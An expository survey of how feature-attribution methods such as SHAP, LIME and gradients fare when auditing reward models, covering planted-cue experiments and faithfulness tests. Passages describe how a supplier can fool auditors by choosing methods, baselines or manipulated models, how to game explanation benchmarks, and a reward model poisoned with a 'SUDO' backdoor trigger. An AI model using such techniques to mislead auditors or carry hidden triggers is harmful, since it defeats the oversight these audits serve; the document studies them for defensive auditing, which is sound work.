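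*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) studies functions whose inputs and output are all yes or no. It calls a feature irrelevant to a prediction if the feature belongs to no minimal set of features that is enough to guarantee that prediction. One of its examples can be restated as a grading rule in which a response passes if it is correct and either cites a source or is polite. A response that is polite but wrong and has no source fails. Being wrong is enough to guarantee this, so the other two features are irrelevant. With all eight combinations equally likely in the baseline, the Shapley values are −0.417 for correctness, −0.042 for the missing source and 0.083 for politeness.

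The two small numbers are correct, because politeness does help other responses to pass, but they are misleading if the auditor wants to know why this response failed. The relevant feature ranks first in this example, but in other cases an irrelevant feature can rank above it. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with misleading Shapley values exist for any number of features above two or three. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) searched through functions of a few features by brute force and reports that an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one in 61.75% of them, so such cases are not rare among them. Trained reward models are not a random sample of these functions, so their rate could be much lower or higher.

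### Explanations from a party with something to hide

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to deceive the auditor. But if models that behave in opposite ways can have the same attributions, a supplier could look for a model that behaves as the supplier wants and has attributions the auditor will approve. Researchers have shown that this is feasible. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that decided by race or gender alone, yet both methods gave innocuous explanations for them. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, made gradient explanations of text models misleading without affecting the models' predictions. Neither team worked with reward models, but auditors would use the same attribution methods on them.

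A supplier may not need to tamper with anything to mislead an auditor. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative contexts, in which everyone wants to understand the model, from adversarial ones, in which the party providing the explanation has interests opposed to the recipient's. A developer debugging their own reward model is in a cooperative context. A company seeking an outside auditor's approval for its reward model is in an adversarial one, and it can influence the explanation through several ordinary decisions.

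The company can choose the explanation method and its settings. Krishna and colleagues documented that methods disagree, which is a nuisance when everyone is cooperating but lets this company pick the explanation that suits it. It can also choose among equally accurate models. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on diabetes data. The two agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a case on which they agreed. *Signal or noise*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found that attributions from networks trained with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the networks performed well. A supplier could train several models and submit the one with the most reassuring attributions.

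The choice of reference data can also change the attribution. In an example from Bordt and colleagues with two population groups, switching the SHAP baseline from one group to the whole dataset moves almost all the credit from one feature to another. Politeness likewise lost all its credit in the earlier two-feature example when the baseline response was also polite.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor could hardly object to any of these choices, because complicated models have no uniquely correct explanation to compare with. Even with full access to the source code and training data, the auditor could confirm only that the supplier ran a standard method properly, not that another standard method would have been more appropriate. They also show that an explanation may depend very little on what a model has learned. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with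 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of one trained on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues recommend that auditors ignore explanations from the opposed party. An auditor has to query the model to check whether an explanation has anything to do with it, and an auditor who can query the model can test for the suspected flaw without the explanation. This is convincing for flaws the auditor can name. For flaws that nobody has thought of, an auditor may still want attributions as a source of ideas, and should then compute them independently, choosing the method and baseline themselves. The supplier could still influence those attributions by changing the model, as Slack, Wang and their colleagues did.

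### What protects an auditor

An auditor who cannot query the model is in a very weak position. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) analyse an auditor who receives random inputs, each with the model's output and an explanation, and wants to check the explanations. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should hold within some region around the input. To check the rule, the auditor needs other inputs from the same region, and with many features these are extremely rare. Suppose there are 20 independent features with evenly spread values, and the region covers half the range of each. The region then contains one input in $2^{20}$, so the auditor would need about a million inputs to expect one other in the region.

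Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users who pool their decisions and explanations will never be able to audit the explanations this way, and that an auditor needs fuller access to the model. Their framework covers LIME and gradient methods but not SHAP, which doesn't specify a region. They also stress that passing this check would be necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead in other ways.

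*XAudit* (2022) reports more encouraging results. In its experiments, explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the worst cases remained bad. But it leaves approximate and incorrect explanations to future work, so this benefit depends on the supplier being honest. The two results are compatible because explanations can save an auditor work if there is already a reason to trust them, but establishing that trust from the outside takes a lot of work.

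If an auditor has access to the model, the best protection is to test it on realistic inputs. A reward model influences a policy only through the scores it gives the policy's responses. Making the attributions look harmless leaves any flaw in those scores, where tests can find it, and a supplier who corrects the scores has removed the flaw. The classifiers that Slack and colleagues built still discriminated on real data, so an auditor who compared their decisions for different groups would have noticed. Bordt and colleagues recommend this kind of test, using a dataset the auditor chooses. The auditor should also check that the tested model is the one the developer will use.

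Researchers have also proposed defences for the explanation methods. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, survey more than 50 papers on attacks and defences. The defences include combining several explanation methods, choosing the altered inputs more carefully and training models to have more stable explanations. Researchers still debate whether it is better to repair the methods or the models. Repairing the models has a drawback for an outside audit because the supplier does the training.

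Combining methods works if the attacker prepared for only one of them. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment of Slack and colleagues on data about criminal defendants, with nearly the same results. They then multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The product resisted attacks better than either method alone, but it got worse as the attacks improved. They acknowledge having no attack designed for the combination, so the comparison was not quite fair. A supplier who knows which combination the auditor uses could prepare for it.

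### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also give positive advice. The auditor should first state exactly what they want to know, and then evaluate the model on inputs that answer the question. Suppose the question is whether changing one feature by up to $\delta$ ever changes the output by at least $\varepsilon$. The auditor picks $n$ random values of the feature within that range and looks for a change in the output. If there is none to find, the auditor will never report one, so the specificity is 1. If the output can't change by more than $L$ per unit of the feature, the sensitivity is

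$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The fraction arises because the output cannot jump. If the output differs by $\varepsilon$ at some point inside the range, it must also differ, by a smaller amount, at every point less than $\varepsilon/L$ away on either side. A random value falls in this interval with a probability of at least $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$. With $L=1$, a 5% change in the feature ($\delta$) and a 1% change in the output ($\varepsilon$), this probability is 0.4, and five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92%.

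The number of evaluations needed rises steeply if the auditor wants to vary many features together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, under the same conditions, a sensitivity of over 90% for ten features takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. Testing the features one at a time would take only about 50, but could miss an effect that appears only in certain combinations. The guarantee also requires a value for $L$, which may be unknown for a large reward model. Without it, the auditor can still be certain of any change they find, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that none exists.

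Knowing $L$ does not solve the problem for SHAP or integrated gradients. In the first column of the length table, no slope is steeper than one point per 100 words, yet all three models have an attribution of zero. Two evaluations, one at 400 words and one at 600, distinguish them, although with real text someone has to write both versions without changing anything else that matters. The auditor also has to choose lengths that fit the concern. In the model that rises near 500 words and has $b=-2.5$, a 600-word response scores 1 point and a 1,000-word response scores −9, so two tests near 500 words would mislead the auditor about a policy that already writes 1,000-word responses.

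## Searching for a flaw nobody has named: experiments with planted cues

Querying a model directly only works for cues that somebody has thought of. Attribution can reveal others, as LIME did with the word "Posting". But we can't tell from one success how many cues LIME misses, because nobody has a complete list of the cues a real model relies on. Researchers therefore plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the explanations reveal it.

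### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran such experiments on image classifiers. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. In one experiment, they trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five age groups, with the tag "MGH" added to the training images of children before puberty. They trained other networks on images with a pattern of stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag. They repeated these experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

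A network trained on tagged images might still ignore the tag, so the researchers tested each network. They took untagged images that the network had not placed in the pre-puberty group, added the tag, and measured the share it now placed in that group. If the share was above 85%, they treated the network as relying on the cue. They called a network clean if the share was below 10% for every class and all three cues.

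They tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network. They compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images, and read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The "ideal map" in the table gives credit only to the cue.

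| Maps compared, hand X-rays | Desired value | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network relying on the tag, and ideal map | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Network relying on the blur, and ideal map | High | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Clean network shown the tag, and ideal map | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Clean network and network relying on the tag, images without the tag | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

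The methods found the tag moderately well and missed the blur. They also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag almost as much for clean networks as for networks that relied on it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored higher for clean networks (0.76) than for networks that used the tag (0.71). An auditor could therefore learn little from a highlighted tag about whether the network depended on it, although some of the highlighting for clean networks may be correct, because a clean network could still respond slightly to the tag.

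The last row represents an auditor who sees only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this auditor could not detect the flaw from the maps. Their figures are less clear, because for three of the four methods the similarity is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. That difference may still be useless to the auditor, since maps can also differ between two equally good networks trained with different random seeds. To interpret the row, one would need to know how similar the maps of two clean networks are.

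Adebayo and colleagues also tested two methods that don't produce heat maps. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept for which the user supplies example images, and influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, but not the blur. When nobody tested for the planted cue, TCAV's scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal it.

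### Did the network need the cue?

The ideal map may be too strict a standard, because a network that relies on the tag may also use the bones. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, where the background always matched the label. A network trained on it could classify well using the animal, the background or both, so a map highlighting the animal wasn't necessarily wrong.

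They removed the ambiguity by making everything except the cue useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species, kept each label with probability $r$ and switched it otherwise, and then applied a cue, such as a watermark or a blur, to all images with one of the new labels. Without the cue, no network can expect an accuracy above

$$\max(r,\,1-r)$$

With $r=0.5$ this is 50%. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95%, so they must have relied almost entirely on the cue, and nearly all the attribution should fall in the area the cue affects. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in an area that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

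### What people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants had a warning that the classifier might rely on spurious cues. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Model relying on cue, no warning | Model relying on cue, warning |
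|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group rejected the flawed model without a warning, and only the TCAV group rejected it with one. The SmoothGrad maps did make people somewhat more doubtful, which could be useful if doubt leads an auditor to run further tests. But influence functions lowered the rating of the clean model just as much.

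Adebayo and colleagues advise using attribution to confirm a visible cue that the auditor already suspects, on inputs that contain it. An auditor who doesn't suspect the cue will find such inputs only by chance. If 1% of responses contain the cue, a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one.

### Comparing explanations from 200 networks

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute both the measurements and the conclusion. On a simple task with hearts and ovals, they found that a heat map of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, while a perfect explanation scored 1.000. A heat map can therefore score high without showing anything about the model, which also weakens the evidence for false alarms in the hand X-rays.

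They propose to measure how much information about the cue an explanation contains, whether or not a person can see it. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. If the classifier is good enough, its average loss in bits is approximately

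$$\ell\approx 1-D_{\text{JS}}$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of network produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. In practice the classifiers were rarely that good, so the score they report is simply the accuracy, with 50% for guessing. These are the results for integrated gradients on two sets of computer-generated shapes:

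| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, no cue and unaffected class | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, no cue and unaffected class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier could identify a network that relied on a cue by looking at the network's heat map of an image without that cue. This worked even if the image belonged to a class that had never appeared with the cue. Cardozo and colleagues found nothing in these maps that a person could recognise as a warning. They suggest that learning to rely on the cue also changes how a network processes unrelated images. The classifier may therefore have detected a side effect of training with the cue, which would reveal that something was wrong but not what.

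An auditor with one reward model can't calculate this score, even with a clean model for comparison, because the classifier has to learn which differences are due to the cue and which to chance. That would take dozens of models with the cue and dozens without it, and the auditor would have to know the cue to train them. An auditor who knew the cue could add it to some responses and score them again, which would be much less work. Each classifier in these experiments was trained and tested on the same cue, so the cue is "unknown" only in that nobody points it out in the image. A classifier trained on many planted cues might recognise a new one, but these experiments didn't test that.

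### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, carried out a planted-cue test on text. They added invented words to the vocabulary and inserted them into extra training examples, which made the datasets 20% larger. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- Single word: one invented word means a positive label and another a negative one.
- Word in context: these words determine the label only if a third invented word is also present.
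- Ordered pair: both words are present, and their order determines the label.

The trained models were almost 100% accurate on new texts whose labels followed the shortcut, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The planted words therefore had to be the most important ones. Sarpong and Commey value this protocol because it establishes what the model relies on, unlike a comparison with words that people marked as evidence.

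The table gives results for BERT and an LSTM on film reviews of about 200 words. Each figure is the share of planted words that the method ranked in the top one or two, depending on the shortcut.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, size only | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
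| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

No method was best for both models. The size of the gradient worked very well for BERT, but on the LSTM it typically found only one of the two words. In the LSTM, gradient × input found all the single-word shortcuts but just over a third of the words in the context shortcut, so a method that finds one kind of cue may miss another.

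Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient for each word, instead of taking their overall size, lowered the share for single words from 0.99 to about 0.4. For integrated gradients on BERT, the share was 0.99 with a baseline of placeholder words but 0.59 with all embeddings set to zero, the baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text. An auditor of a real reward model has no planted word to check the settings against. Even the best method for BERT doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the score, because the size of a gradient has no sign.

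These shortcuts are also unusually easy to find because the invented words fully determine the label. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more natural cue and GPT-2, a text-generating language model closer in design to current reward models. They put one actor's name into a few positive film reviews and another's into a few negative ones, about 0.3% of the training data in total. When a positive review contained the "negative" actor, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%.

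Eshuijs and colleagues then compared the attribution of the planted name with that of a random name in the same review. LIME separated planted from random names better than integrated gradients. They also tested a new method that traces the output of selected attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between words) back to individual words. It did about as well as LIME by one measure and better by another, and it needed only one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. These results are encouraging for cues that consist of a name, but the researchers knew which name to look at. An auditor would have to notice it among all the other words with high attributions.

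### Length and tone have no place in the text

Bastings and colleagues chose shortcuts made of words because attributions to words are a natural way to display them. They doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts. Length is harder still. Suppose a reward model gives one point per 100 words and ignores everything else, and an auditor explains the score of a 200-word response:

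| Method | Attribution of each word | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| LIME or Shapley values, missing words deleted | 0.01 | 2 |
| LIME or Shapley values, missing words replaced by a placeholder | 0 | 0 |
| Plain gradient with respect to the embeddings | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of 200 placeholders | 0 | 0 |

Only deletion changes the length, so the other three calculations correctly give zero. But these three include the settings that worked best for planted words. Bastings and colleagues found that LIME was usually more precise when it replaced words with a placeholder than when it deleted them. An auditor who uses placeholders for this reason will find more planted words but miss any effect of length.

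Deletion isn't much better in practice. If the model also gave 0.3 points for the word "certainly", that word would rank first, with 30 times the attribution of any other word, although length contributes almost seven times as many points in total. A length threshold is even harder to detect. If a response gets one point for exceeding 150 words, deleting any single word from a 200-word response changes nothing, and the exact Shapley value of each word is only 0.005. Tone is easier to detect because an upbeat answer contains words like "wonderful", but the auditor still has to recognise what the highlighted words have in common.

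In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) look for such cues without attribution. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes patterns as small programs, such as a test of whether a text exceeds a certain length. Their software runs these programs on the whole dataset, keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data, and edits texts to test whether a trained model depends on them. The last step matters because a model may not use a pattern that correlates with a label. In a dataset of sentence pairs, one pattern multiplied the odds of a label by ten, but neither of two classifiers relied on it.

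They applied the search, without the last step, to RewardBench 2, a set of preference comparisons for testing reward models. In one of its six parts, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned length or formatting rather than particular words. These patterns are in the benchmark's labels, and no reward model was involved, so the result doesn't show that any model rewards them. But it gives an auditor cues to test that highlighting words would probably never suggest. The search can't find patterns of tone or style, because a short program can't capture them.

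### The missing test on a reward model

No published experiment appears to have planted a cue in preference data and then tested whether SHAP, LIME or gradients recover it from the reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) comes closest, with a reward model trained with 10% poisoned examples that reverses its preferences when the prompt contains the word "SUDO". The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected the features that the trigger activated most, then highlighted the words that activated them, which included the trigger.

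When the researchers suppressed the selected features, the model again preferred the right response in about 95% of cases with the trigger, which is good evidence that the features matter. The highlights are weaker evidence for an audit, because the researchers needed to know the trigger to select the features, and they show examples of the highlights without counting how often the highlights succeed.

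Planting a cue in a reward model is easy enough. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a reward model trained on ordinary preference data favoured responses with lists 51% of the time. After the researchers added just 0.7% of pairs in which the preferred response had a list, this rose to 77.5%. A proper test of attribution could proceed as follows:

1. Choose cues of several kinds, such as a rare word, an ordered pair of words, lists, length and an upbeat tone.
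2. For each cue, train several reward models on data in which the preferred response has the cue, and several on the same responses with the preference assigned at random. The second group sees the cue but has no reason to reward it.
3. Add the cue to new responses and measure the average change in score, $\Delta=\mathbb{E}[r(x,y_{\text{cue}})-r(x,y)]$. It should be clearly positive in the first group and near zero in the second.
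4. Explain differences between two responses to the same prompt, with all settings fixed in advance. Record the cue's rank, and compare the sign and size of its attribution with $\Delta$.
5. Give the explanations to auditors who know neither the cues nor which models have one, and give other auditors only the responses and scores. Count the cues they name correctly and the false alarms.

For tone, the third step would need rewrites that keep the content the same. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes using a language model to make answers extremely upbeat, but the rewriting instructions also remove the useful information. With such rewrites, the score could drop because of the lost content even if the reward model rewards the tone.

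The experiments include auditors who get no explanations, because some cues may be easy to find without them. Someone who sorts a few hundred responses by score may well notice that the long ones are at the top.

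## Testing faithfulness in language models: why the verdict depends on the test

Planted-cue experiments work because the researchers know in advance what the model relies on. An auditor with a finished reward model doesn't know this and can only check an attribution against the model itself. Researchers do this by altering the input or the model and seeing whether the output or the attribution changes as it should, but an attribution can pass one of these tests and fail another.

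### Removing the highlighted words

The best-known tests for text come from *ERASER* (2019), by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues. It is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. Agreement with these marks measures only plausibility, so the benchmark adds two measures of faithfulness. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to its own prediction for the text $x$, and let $h$ be the words that an explanation ranks highest. Then

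$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus h),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(h)$$

where $x\setminus h$ is the text without those words and $p(h)$ is the model's output for those words alone. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should change the output. It should have a low sufficiency value, because keeping only those words should change little.

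An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other if the evidence is redundant. In the earlier example, the first apology earns a point and further ones earn nothing. If a response has two apologies, an explanation that highlights one of them has perfect sufficiency but a comprehensiveness of zero, because the other still earns the point. DeYoung and colleagues offered both measures as simple first proposals and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

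The main problem is that removing words creates an off-distribution input, a text unlike those the model saw in training. If the output drops, the removed words may have been important, or the model may be reacting to a broken text. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be for photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

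Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument is incomplete. For one trained model, the output clearly changed because someone replaced the words. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but its output for unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on accidents such as the random seed. They imagine a model that has learned to classify single words as positive or negative, and someone who explains a prediction by replacing the word with a placeholder that never occurred in training. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the placeholder, which the data did nothing to determine. A reward model is in much the same position with an empty or broken response, since preference pairs rarely include one.

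Hase and colleagues also compared LIME, integrated gradients and other methods with a random search, which tries many sets of words and keeps the one that scores best on the test. With equal computing budgets on six text datasets, only a search method they designed consistently beat the random search. A high score on these measures is therefore fairly easy to get by optimising for it directly.

A model's developer can also raise the scores without improving the explanations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes adding a detector that recognises altered texts, so that the system can respond to them differently. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness score of LIME explanations rose from 0.09 to 0.73, while the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.4. On medical texts, even the score of random explanations rose from 0.05 to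 0.65. A supplier who knows how an auditor alters the text could do the same with a reward model.

### Making the damage familiar

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They replace the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in every training and test picture, train new networks on the altered pictures and measure how much accuracy falls. The more it falls, the better they rate the method. On three photograph datasets, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. Two methods that average the squared gradients, or take the variance of the gradients, over many noisy copies of each picture did much better.

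Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because it tests a different model from the one being audited. The reward model in the earlier example rewards only length, in data where length and accuracy rise together. If an auditor removes all information about length and trains a new reward model, the new model will learn to use accuracy and predict preferences nearly as well. Under ROAR, length would then appear unimportant, although the audited model uses nothing else. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide one another in this way.

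ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and in 76 of 81 with another. The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when they removed half of each picture as scattered random pixels, but 28% when they removed half as a single random rectangle. Something similar could happen with text, where a missing sentence is harder to reconstruct than the same number of scattered words.

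In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) raise a further problem with ROAR: the pattern of gaps can itself reveal the right label to the retrained network. They instead fine-tune one copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, so no attribution method influences the training. They then test an explanation by removing a random selection of the features it highlights, and repeat this with different selections. They never remove a larger share of the input than was missing in training. For example, if the copy was trained on texts with up to 10% of their words missing, and an explanation highlights 50 words of a 200-word response, the test removes at most 20 of the 50 each time.

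To check the method, Zheng and colleagues replaced growing shares of an explanation with noise and tested whether F-Fidelity ranked the noisier versions lower. In one image experiment, where a perfect correlation was −1, F-Fidelity got −0.60 and ordinary removal got 0.81, which means ordinary removal ranked the explanations almost backwards. But on two text datasets with an LSTM, ordinary removal already ranked the explanations almost perfectly, so the evidence that fine-tuning helps with text is weak. The check also shows only that a test detects added noise, so the original explanation could still be wrong.

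Another approach is to include altered inputs in the original training. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text with most words missing, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this from the start of pretraining, with a placeholder for missing words. They define an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effect of an alteration within some tolerance ("agreement") and the model's training covered that kind of alteration ("validity"). An auditor can measure agreement on a finished reward model but usually has to work without validity.

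### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) altered the model rather than the input in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. An attribution that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its attributions with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

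The plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers were randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several layers were randomised, but the signs of the attributions had changed so much that their rank correlation with the originals was about zero, which someone looking only at the pictures would have missed.

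Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that noise passes the randomisation test easily, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also found that randomising one layer of a ResNet, a common type of image network, left the network's outputs strongly correlated with the original ones. Such networks have connections that bypass individual layers, so much of the calculation survives, and a faithful explanation should stay partly the same. Guided backpropagation fails the randomisation test but did better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients when they covered parts of the image and measured the change in output, so the two tests rank the methods in opposite orders.

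*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that a version of SHAP for neural networks responded to random weights in image models, but that results depend on how the weights are drawn. LIME and Kernel SHAP should pass a randomisation test almost automatically, because they are calculated from the model's outputs, which change when the weights do.

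An auditor may learn more by comparing a reward model's attributions with those computed for the same model before it learned from any preferences. If the two sets closely match, the attributions reflect very little of what preference training added. Even if they differ, the attributions may be wrong.

### One explanation, two verdicts

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) leave the model unchanged and compare each explanation with randomly chosen words. They argue that F-Fidelity measures how faithful an explanation would be if the model understood altered inputs, whereas an audit concerns the model that people will use. Altering random words damages the input in the same way as altering the highlighted ones, so an explanation's score counts as evidence of faithfulness only if it beats the score for random words.

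Their measure is the share of the model's score that remains when the explanation's top words stay in place and something happens to the others:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{s(h)-s(\varnothing)}{s(x)-s(\varnothing)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score for the full text, $s(h)$ the score after the alteration, and $s(\varnothing)$ the score for an empty text. In their example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, an empty text gets 0.50, and the explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, so the retention is

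$$\frac{0.72-0.50}{0.78-0.50}=0.79$$

Infill, the alternative to deletion, replaces the other words with words from other texts in the dataset, avoiding any that indicate a label. For both deletion and infill, Basu and Chakraborty repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of words, each the same size as the explanation. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats.

| | Deletion | Infill |
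|---|---|---|
| Altered text | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retention | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

They call win rates above 60% faithful, 55–60% weakly faithful, 50–55% near random, and anything lower worse than random. (The example labels the 68% only "weakly faithful", which doesn't fit this scale.)

They applied the test to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, with up to 500 texts per task and the top 20% of words as the explanation. The attributions came from gradients or from attention, the weights with which a language model combines information from different words. These are some of the win rates for attention:

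| Model and task | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, logical relation of two sentences | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1, long film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-2, short film reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, logical relation of two sentences | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The first row has the largest gap, 44 percentage points. On the same task, the gradient's win rate was about 84% with deletion and 83% with infill. An auditor using only deletion would have slightly preferred attention to the gradient, but with infill, attention looks worse than random and the gradient looks very good.

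A gap this large was unusual. Across all 28 combinations of model and task, the median difference between attention's win rates with deletion and infill was about 3 points. In five combinations, the two win rates fell on opposite sides of the 55% line, and an auditor couldn't have known in advance which five. In a small test with GPT-2, attention's win rate fell from 59.8% when words were deleted to about 13% when they were replaced with a placeholder. Basu and Chakraborty left placeholders out of the main experiment because they make models like GPT-2 produce degenerate output.

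When words were deleted, the explanations did worse than random words in 18 of 56 settings, and 14 of these used gradients. In some short reviews, the gradient method ranked the word "a" first, ignoring the adjectives. But half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty publish for other settings extend up to 5.5 points either side. These nine explanations may therefore have been uninformative rather than worse than random. The other nine were clearly worse than random, and the lowest win rate was 29.5%, for GPT-2's gradient on the sentence pairs.

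That lowest figure also depended on the wording of the task. In a separate test with three different prompts, GPT-2's gradient had win rates of 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6% on the sentence pairs. The model was right about a third of the time, no better than guessing among the three possible answers, so there may have been little reasoning for any attribution to capture.

Basu and Chakraborty did not test SHAP, and they did not test LIME on any of the seven language models. An appendix applies LIME, integrated gradients, attention and gradients to BERT. On short film reviews, LIME was significantly better than random words for 11.4% of texts, and the other three methods for none. On long reviews, gradients were significantly better for 57.4% of texts and LIME for none. On the remaining three datasets, every method had a rate of 0%. With 100 random sets per text, the smallest possible p-value is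 1/101, so the correction for testing 500 texts yields either no significant results or at least 50. Where the rate is 0%, some explanations may therefore have stood out, but too few for the correction to accept any of them.

Infill is also an imperfect check on deletion. It keeps the text's length, but "gorgeous a seductive an" is hardly more natural than "gorgeous seductive". Agreement between the two tests is better evidence than either result alone, but both still measure how the model reacts to unnatural text.

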